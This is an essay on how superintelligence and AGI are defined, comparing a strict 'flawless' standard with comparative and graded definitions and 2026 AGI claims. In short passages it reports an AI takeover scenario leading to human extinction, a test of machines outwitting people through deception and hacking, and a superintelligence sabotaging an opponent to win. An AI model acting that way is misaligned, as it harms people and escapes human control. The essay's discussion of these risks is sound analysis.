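# Superintelligence as Flawless Abstraction and Prediction: Definitions, Limits and the Boundary with AGI

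## The terms and the strict definition

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of mental work. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually mean a machine, which they call artificial superintelligence (ASI). Most of them require only that it be much better than people. A stricter definition requires it to abstract and predict flawlessly, beyond anything humans can do. The difference matters because the stricter definition may be impossible to meet.

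Both views depend on what intelligence is. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions and distilled them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Sotala explains their formal version in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* At each step, the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence depends on how much reward it can collect, averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Intelligence in this sense is success across many kinds of task, and it comes in degrees. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that universal measures of this sort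 treat a value judgement, about which abilities are worth having, as a neutral technical choice. That objection is fair for any particular list of tasks, but the general idea is still useful for sorting out the vocabulary.

A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is still narrow AI, because it cannot do unrelated tasks such as booking a train ticket. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, describes how programmers reduced chess to a search through a tree of moves and countermoves. Chess suits that treatment because the rules fix every legal move and both players can see the whole position. Engines learned to win without the general intelligence that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 they would need.

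Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad competence at roughly human level, though definitions differ on which humans and tasks to use for comparison. A single AGI system could, for example, play chess, book a train ticket and write a complaint. Superintelligence is equally broad but more competent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI near the level of the median person and superintelligence far above it. The report excludes AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because it is superhuman in only one domain.

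### Where the words came from

The idea is older than either term. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and he concluded that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

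Good's argument only requires the first machine to be better than human designers, so the machine does not have to be perfect. If it already abstracted and predicted without flaw, the argument would partly stall, because its successors could improve only on speed and cost. Good also thought that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

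The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about the risk of arms races between states that could manufacture weapons molecule by molecule. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase for an AI that could replace a human brain in essentially any industrial or military job, such as running a mine or planning a battle. The AI did not have to be conscious. He added that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because the machine would not tire and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. This early definition therefore did not clearly separate AGI from whatever lies beyond it.

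The term spread by another route. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities in about 2002 and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed some friends, and Legg, who had previously worked for him, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much love the phrase but used it, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. One of his reservations, which bears on the strict definition, was that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

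The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term "superintelligence", which he adopted in a 1997 paper. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He leaves open whether it would have experiences and what it would be made of; it could be a computer or cultured brain tissue, for example. Neither this definition nor his later, more widely quoted one requires perfection, though AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, ranks the later one as by far the highest bar among the common terms for advanced AI.

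### Four demands in one line

The strict definition of superintelligence is flawless abstraction and prediction beyond human capability. Looser versions are easy to find. IBM (2023), for example, describes an ASI as "a nearly perfect supercomputer".

*Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, by the freelance technology writer La Forte, comes closer to the strict definition. He defines superintelligence as a system that simulates every possibility and then picks the right one with 100 percent accuracy, without running any experiments. He calls anything less "supercharged general intelligence", which he compares to millions of the smartest people in a field working around the clock. He argues that nobody can build a superintelligence, because a system that is always right would have to contain an exact simulation of the world, which would need infinite computation.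 If its owners capped the computation, the knowledge it needed might be in the part of the simulation that was never run.

La Forte's post does not deal with abstraction, so it covers only part of the strict definition. The bigger difficulty is that his conclusion depends on the definition he starts with. Someone who uses "superintelligence" as Good or Bostrom did can accept everything he says about infinite computation without changing their view, since La Forte himself thinks the supercharged kind is not far away. If his argument works, he has shown that one definition describes something impossible.

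The strict definition requires a superintelligence to be both superhuman and flawless at abstraction and at prediction.

The definition requires superhuman ability because perfect performance is easy on some tasks. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, points out that even a superintelligence could not win that game against a human and could only play optimally. Without the words "beyond human capability", a well-taught child would meet the standard for tic-tac-toe. But no system can exceed human capability at a task people already do perfectly, so the requirement has to apply either to a system's abilities as a whole or only to tasks where it is possible to outperform the best humans.

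"Flawless" sets a fixed upper limit instead of a margin over human performance, and there are decent reasons to want one. Good did not specify how far a machine must go to "far surpass" people. Human performance also improves with better technology and education, which, as Genewein and colleagues concede, makes any human yardstick a moving target. A standard of perfection does not change. It also has a practical attraction, which La Forte illustrates with climate change. Unless a machine is never wrong, people will have to argue over whether its proposals would work, as they do now.

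"Flawless" is ambiguous. It might mean doing as well as possible or always getting the right answer, and a machine could do one without the other. For example, a flawless tic-tac-toe player does as well as the game allows, but it can only draw against a competent opponent.

Abstraction is the use of a simpler description that keeps what matters for some set of questions. Good gave the example of a listener who hears a word and tends to remember the word but not its precise sound, which leaves less to store and process. Roitblat discusses the old puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A computer could try one arrangement after another, but even the full board has more than 12 million of them. It is simpler to notice that every domino covers one black square and one red square,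 while the two missing corners were the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. The colour count ignores nearly everything else about the board, and it also settles the question for larger boards cut in the same way.

Without the abstraction requirement, a large enough lookup table would qualify. Chess programmers have built tables that correctly predict the outcome under best play for every position with only a few pieces left. Within that range the tables are superhuman and make no mistakes, but nobody would call one a superintelligence. Good had a similar worry in the 1960s. He thought a machine that beat a grandmaster with a stored trap would have won "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 distinct starting positions, so that a program could not rely on memorised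 openings.

Prediction matters to the definition because so much else reduces to it. Sotala reads Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence to mean that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from as few observations as possible, to predict which of its actions will bring the most reward. He likewise treats human expertise as knowing which action will best serve one's goals. This reading also fills a gap in the strict definition, which mentions neither goals nor actions. A machine that perfectly forecast only the weather would have a narrow ability, while one that could forecast the result of every action open to it would be formidable at nearly anything once someone gave it a goal.

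It makes sense to pair abstraction with prediction. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, combine them as "abstract prediction", which they list with long-term compressed memory and active learning among the core components of a capacity they think AI lacks on the path to superintelligence. However, abstract prediction can be a necessary component without being perfect.

A case that Sotala takes from the psychologist Gary Klein shows how abstraction and prediction work together in people. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect. The room was much hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and strangely quiet for that much heat. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor they had been standing on collapsed as soon as they left. The fire was in a basement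 he didn't know about. He had an abstraction, the typical kitchen fire, which he used to predict the heat, the noise and the effect of water. The abstraction was wrong about this fire, but it still saved the crew because he took its failed predictions as a warning. A superintelligence might have enormously better models of this kind, but the strict definition requires models that never fail.

### Better than people, or never wrong

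Comparative definitions measure a system against people, while the strict definition measures it against the truth, or at least against the best that anything could do. Suppose the best human experts get one forecast in ten wrong, and a machine, on every subject, gets one in ten thousand wrong when it could have got them all right. The machine is well on its way to superintelligence by Good's standard or Bostrom's, if not already there, but it fails the strict standard and would still fail at one error in a billion. Several writers who use a comparative definition explicitly reject perfection as the standard. Genewein and colleagues write that ASI is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they reserve the name "universal AI" for the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, which real machines can only approximate. Yudkowsky allows that a superintelligence might misjudge the number of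 hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but he denies that a human could tell in advance which way the estimate will be off. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, gives a physical reason not to expect perfect prediction. In chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it makes large-scale motion unpredictable, and no amount of intelligence removes it. Comparative definitions also specify breadth, which the strict definition leaves to the reader. Unless "abstraction and prediction" means abstraction and prediction about nearly everything, a flawless specialist could meet the strict definition.

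This leaves three questions. The first is which definitions compete, since people can use the same word to mean different things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this an "illusion of consensus" in the case of AGI, and they think it applies to "superintelligence" too. The second is whether a superintelligence has to be flawless, and whether anything could be. The third is whether a clear line separates superintelligence from AGI. The strict definition is attractive because it would provide one. A system that makes a single avoidable error would still be on the AGI side, however far it surpasses humans. Genewein and colleagues instead place AGI and superintelligence on a continuum and give no exact threshold.

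## Competing definitions of AGI

Where the line between AGI and superintelligence falls depends on what AGI means. Definitions of AGI differ both in the level of performance they require and in what they measure. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts them by what they count as an achievement and argues that the best-known ones measure different quantities, such as the work a system can do, its scores on tests of mental ability, and how efficiently it learns new skills. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

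An imaginary system makes the differences between the definitions easier to see. It proves theorems that no mathematician has managed to prove, and it handles most written questions and short desk tasks about as well as a typical skilled adult. But it retains nothing it learns at work, so it cannot learn a new job over a month. In an accounts office, it would need the same instructions on the thirtieth day as on the first.

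### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition doesn't depend on how a system works inside or whether it is conscious. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions, counts that as a strength, along with the use of money as a yardstick. The paper also identifies gaps. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. A system also produces economic value only when someone puts it to work, and a machine that could do most jobs might be doing none of them because the law forbids it or customers refuse.

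OpenAI's charter does not specify whether physical work such as plumbing counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. Most definitions of AGI no longer include physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a generally intelligent machine to be able to grease a car. Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped such tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

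A blunter economic test reportedly came out of OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. According to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), an AI passes if it can generate $100 billion in profit. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives the figure as revenue, which would be much easier to reach. Either way, it is a poor test of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent, and a brilliant system that its owner gave away would never pass. The two companies have since replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with a fixed term, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

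### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues propose a series of levels instead of a single threshold. They rate a system by depth, meaning how well it performs compared with people, and by breadth, which is either narrow or general. Level 0 covers tools without AI, and there are five levels above it.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
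| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; a general system here would be an ASI |

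The percentiles refer to adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. To receive a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may far exceed it on some.

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, and Genewein and colleagues use the term AGI for that level. The OpenAI charter's threshold of replacing human labour fits "Exceptional AGI" better, so two leading laboratories have used "AGI" for systems two levels apart.

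The highest level defines superintelligence by comparison with humans. An ASI does a wide range of tasks better than any human can, and it may have abilities that people lack entirely, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Morris and colleagues also list "oracular abilities", meaning high-quality predictions from large volumes of data. They still judge those predictions by whether they are better than everyone else's.

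Applying the percentiles requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues do not supply. They also decline to set the share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing; they propose five grades instead. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing efforts to measure progress do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without those comparisons, nobody can reliably place a general system at the 90th percentile on "most cognitive tasks".

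### Test scores

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They borrow their tests from psychology, starting with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by which test results tend to rise and fall together. From it they take ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 percent of the total score, and 100 percent means AGI.

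Under the scheme, published in October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 of the 10 points for reasoning. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, which covers ordinary tasks such as summarising the ending of a novel draft the user shared the day before, or laying out a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

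The definition sets a higher bar than its wording suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every dimension they test, and a college degree does not guarantee that. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short.

The total can also mislead. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90 percent, yet Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile beside the score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the total is calculated, on the grounds that an extreme weakness in one faculty usually impairs the whole mind. It compares models under a range of averages, some of which penalise weak spots more heavily. For the system described above, an ordinary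 average gives 90 percent, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives zero.

### Learning

In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, rejecting performance as the measure. His definition allows for a system's priors (what its designers built in), its experience (the practice it has had) and the difficulty of generalising (which depends on how far the test departs from that practice). Suppose that two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million. If both started with the same priors, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

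Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term AGI early, has a similar complaint about current models. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he says that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet and would learn better than people do after reading far less than they have.

Chollet's definition is appealing because nobody can train a system in advance for every task it will meet. Its weakness is that it measures how efficiently a system learns but sets no threshold for AGI. Human efficiency is the natural choice, but that again raises the question of which human to use as the standard.

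### Several properties at once

Aguirre denies that there is a single "human level", because people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work. He also expects any AI to be well above people at some things and below them at others. Keep the Future Human therefore defines AGI by combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A "full" AGI works without help or oversight, covers roughly all human intellectual tasks, and performs them at or beyond the level of the top experts. It must also learn efficiently and apply what it learns to new fields. Aguirre concedes that no human meets this standard, and suggests imagining the ten most capable people one knows of combined into one person who never tires. He has two grades below full AGI, one for general systems that match average people and one for general systems that match experts at most tasks but have limited autonomy.

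Aguirre requires a superintelligence to outperform the collective expertise of humanity, which is a higher threshold than the one Morris and colleagues at DeepMind use. They would call a system an ASI if it were slightly better than the best individual in every field. Aguirre would still call it an AGI if it did not outperform all those individuals working together.

At the other extreme, some people require only breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that large language models were already AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word of a text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He treats the level of performance as a separate question, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but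 barely articulate.

### One system, seven verdicts

The theorem-proving system that cannot learn a job fares very differently under these definitions.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | Yes | It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks |
| $100 billion in profit | Yes, if it earns the money | Only the accounts count |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Most jobs involve learning on the job |
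| DeepMind's levels | At most "Emerging", on the stricter reading | Learning new skills is a prerequisite for generality |
| Ten-domain score | No | With nothing for memory storage, it cannot pass 90 percent |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | No | A month of practice yields no lasting skill |
| Aguirre's full AGI | No | It lacks efficient learning and expert-level breadth |

Proving theorems does little to qualify the system as AGI. Mathematics counts for at most 10 percent of the score in the ten-domain test, and GPT-5 already earned the full 10 percent by answering questions on subjects such as algebra and calculus. Even a major new proof would add nothing to the score. Under the charter, it would count only to the extent that mathematics is paid work.

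Two of the verdicts are open to dispute. Morris and colleagues describe the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, which would keep the system below the "Competent" level. But they do not settle whether any particular task is required. If learning were one cognitive task among hundreds, a system that performed at the median on most of the others would pass.

Whether the system meets the charter's definition depends largely on workarounds. An employer could write down everything the system had been told and give it back each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to cover a weakness. Current models do it by holding very long documents in working memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues argue takes a lot of computation and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right,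 the system fails the charter's definition as well. If someone finds an efficient way to do it, the same system could meet the definition without getting any better at learning.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in an interview. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

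Marcus was right about the definitions. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he said the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for OpenAI's mission, or even its spirit. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) notes that shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vaguely defined word.

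A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, compared what was known about the model with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) covers Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, along with psychometric tests, tests of employment and several newer benchmarks. Its main finding is that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Astra's results bear on several abilities proposed as signs of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested the model on others. For the imitation game, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

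The results it did find are uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which resembles real office workflows. In one set-up, it also reached 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that the organisation behind that test said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Astra's profile partly resembles that of the imaginary theorem-prover. The AutomationBench score casts some doubt on a claim to outperform humans at most paid work, although a success rate alone does not show how well people would do at the same tasks.

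The Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. A company's systems can therefore together have the abilities that some definition of AGI requires, even though no single system qualifies.

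Marcus is one of the 33 people who wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but he used a different standard in answering Huang. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten varied tasks, and success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Ben Goertzel, whose book popularized the term AGI, has used Astra and tells Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a harder test than most of the published ones, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can, but faster, would be well past the median adult.

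People who use different definitions of AGI can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that this happened in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 and critics largely accepted the observations but rejected the label. Huxiu argues that the dispute would have ended if a system had really crossed the threshold, and so takes the dispute as evidence that none has. This doesn't follow, because the dispute could continue over definitions alone.

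Aguilera Briones also tested a typical claim that AGI has arrived against the main families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held up only under a loose performance standard that required little more than what the claim asserted. Graded levels, psychometric tests and measures of learning did not support it, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions on his own, so another scorer might differ on the details. But the results for the imaginary system were similar enough to suggest that the pattern does not depend on his particular scores.

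### Whether to keep the term

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term AGI is no longer useful. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The fuzziness did no harm in the early 2000s, when AI systems could only do narrow tasks such as detecting card fraud or filtering spam, because every definition of AGI implied progress in the same direction. People could also assume that machines would improve smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, and so would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, their abilities have turned out to be uneven. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people who both say "AGI" may have quite different machines in mind. Toner would rather name the specific change that matters, such as AI that can carry out AI research without people, or AI that adapts as readily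 as humans do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI both as a term and as a research goal. They argue that vague goals make for bad science because nobody can refute a claim that hasn't been clearly defined. They describe a "goal lottery", in which money or luck decides what researchers pursue, and give OpenAI's economic definition as an example. They also warn of "generality debt", the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if a company declares it has built AGI, under any definition, nobody else has an immediate reason to act differently.

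A more radical objection is that general intelligence does not exist, even in people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik tells Scientific American that different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other. What makes young children quick, flexible learners also makes them poor long-term planners. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet ordinary computers play far better. The paper argues that people think Carlsen is good at chess only because humans in general are bad at it. Evolution shaped human abilities around survival, and people do not notice the tasks they cannot do.

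Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans have no skill. They prefer this definition partly because it is easier to measure. A definition based on learning can use how quickly a system adapts to a new task, while one based on performance needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

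Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, and that with real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are probably right about the limits, but that does not settle how to use the word "general", which rarely means "universal" in ordinary speech. A general practitioner, for example, does not treat every disease. Their replacement also requires somebody to decide which tasks are important, which is much the same problem as choosing the tasks for a test of AGI.

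*AGI is Here* defends the term AGI as a contrast with narrow AI, and accepts that even a crisp definition will be vague in places when the subject is complicated. Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that definitions exist to pick out important concepts, so people can call Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if that helps to highlight something about it. He thinks it is more accurate to describe current abilities as very jagged, and he notes that employers would not yet prefer an AI to a human for almost any job.

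This defence works for conversation and for setting a broad direction, but much less well when a decision depends on whether a system counts as AGI. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. A contract that ends when AGI arrives has the same problem. In both cases the parties need a test they can apply, and the term "AGI" adds little to that test.

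Toner is, however, content to use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than today's. She admits that this term is fuzzy too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough from current systems for the word to indicate a general direction, as AGI was twenty years ago.

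## What "superhuman" means in definitions of superintelligence

Nearly every definition of superintelligence requires a machine to be superhuman. A full definition would also specify which humans the machine has to beat, by how much, at which tasks, and with how much time and equipment on each side. Most published definitions cover only some of these points, so a system that one writer would call a superintelligence may fall far short of another's definition.

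### Which humans

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass "any man however clever", so the standard was the best individual in each activity. Bostrom set the same standard in the 1990s when he wrote of "the best human brains". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". "Humans" could mean typical people, the best individuals or everyone together. Elsewhere in the book he compares superintelligences with the best current human minds, so he probably still meant the best individuals.

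These definitions compare the machine with individual people, but people rarely do difficult things alone. An AI slightly better than the best living physicist could still fall behind the physics profession, which can split a problem among hundreds of specialists.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use separate words for the two standards in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on the danger of superintelligence. A "superhuman" AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still win at a few tasks. A "superintelligent" AI is too far ahead for any individual or real-world group to compete with it in any practically important domain. Their book mostly uses the words interchangeably, but the difference matters in the book's takeover scenario, where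 the AIs start out only slightly smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching the higher standard.

Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with an even stronger human competitor, a hypothetical, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population. If one brilliant person would do better than any group, they use that person instead. Real organisations have rivalries and badly run meetings, so a machine could outperform every one of them and still lose to this ideal group.

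### By how much

Yudkowsky gives a scale for performance within a single domain:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: impossible to improve on.

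Chess computers have moved up this scale. IBM's Deep Blue was roughly "weakly superhuman" in 1997, when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but lost one of the six games. Today's engines are strongly superhuman. Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either strongly superhuman or optimal. The definition includes "optimal" to cover tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly.

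The scale does not specify how large a "significant" margin is, and other definitions are just as vague. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". In their executive summary, they describe it only as AI "surpassing humans in nearly every domain", which even a tiny margin would satisfy. Alexandr Wang, one of the three and now Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. But the number has no unit. A machine could be a thousand times faster than a human or have a thousandth of the error rate, but it could not be right a thousand times as often as a forecaster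 who is right nine times out of ten.

A universal measure of intelligence would in principle provide a unit for comparing machines with humans. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* gives the example that if humans scored 3.1 on Legg and Hutter's measure, anything above 3.1 would be superhuman. But the essay notes that nobody can compute the measure, so it can't yet be used to classify real machines.

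A system might also count as superintelligent without outperforming experts at any task, since no single person is an expert surgeon, tax lawyer and composer. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between AGI and their own definition of ASI.

### At which tasks

Good required his machine to surpass people in *all* intellectual activities. Taken literally, this means a trivial weakness would disqualify a very powerful machine. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a machine that far surpasses everybody at everything except cooking fine cuisine, and that could still cure cancer or conquer the earth. Bostrom avoids the problem by writing "practically every field" and later "virtually all domains", though these phrases are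 somewhat vague about how many exceptions are allowed.

The same essay proposes a different test, which is whether the machine can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs. An airport train that takes a passenger to the wrong terminal achieves its purpose against the passenger's will, but it doesn't outwit anyone, because it doesn't pursue complex goals in a complex environment. The test is reasonable for someone worried about losing control of AI, but it is too broad as a definition of superintelligence, since a machine that is exceptionally good at deception and hacking might pass without being able to do any science. The essay accepts that such a machine might not be fully general.

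The result also depends on how broadly the task is defined. A real game of tic-tac-toe allows many more actions than the moves on the board, and Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win one might sabotage its opponent.

### With how much time and equipment

Few definitions mention time or equipment, although either can change whether a person or a machine does better. A person with a week and a library may beat a machine with a minute and no references. Goertzel has suggested counting efficiency as part of intelligence, so that an agent that works quickly with few resources counts as smarter than one that gets the same result slowly with more.

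Genewein and colleagues give the most specific definition. Their ASI has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. At a minimum, it must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level humans who work for ten years on a single problem or task, with the technology and cultural artefacts, such as textbooks, available in 2010. The ASI must also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which gives it about a year at most.

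Groups of that size resemble a large corporation or an entire specialised research field. The 2010 date fixes a human baseline that would otherwise keep changing. The date also matters because, with better technology, the humans could in theory build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues think ten years from a 2010 starting point would not be enough for that.

Under this definition, for example, a machine would have to find in one year a better treatment for a particular form of dementia than twenty thousand biologists, chemists and doctors could find in a decade. Nobody will run that comparison, so any judgment would depend on a guess about how well the experts would have done. The guess is easier in fields where large groups have already tried something similar. Even so, the definition is far more specific than "greatly exceeds".

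They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. A chess engine would meet this standard when grandmasters could no longer improve its play by advising it. This definition doesn't depend on an imaginary team from 2010, and it would stay demanding as people got better tools.

Genewein and colleagues set aside the stricter test, under which people can add no useful thinking, for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people who work with powerful AI may keep contributing long after the AI has overtaken them. Second, its name could mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still have to use an ASI to produce things that people find worthwhile. The second reason is more an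 objection to the name than to the test, so the first is the better reason to choose the lower bar, at least in a report about the path from AGI to ASI.

### A definition from game theory

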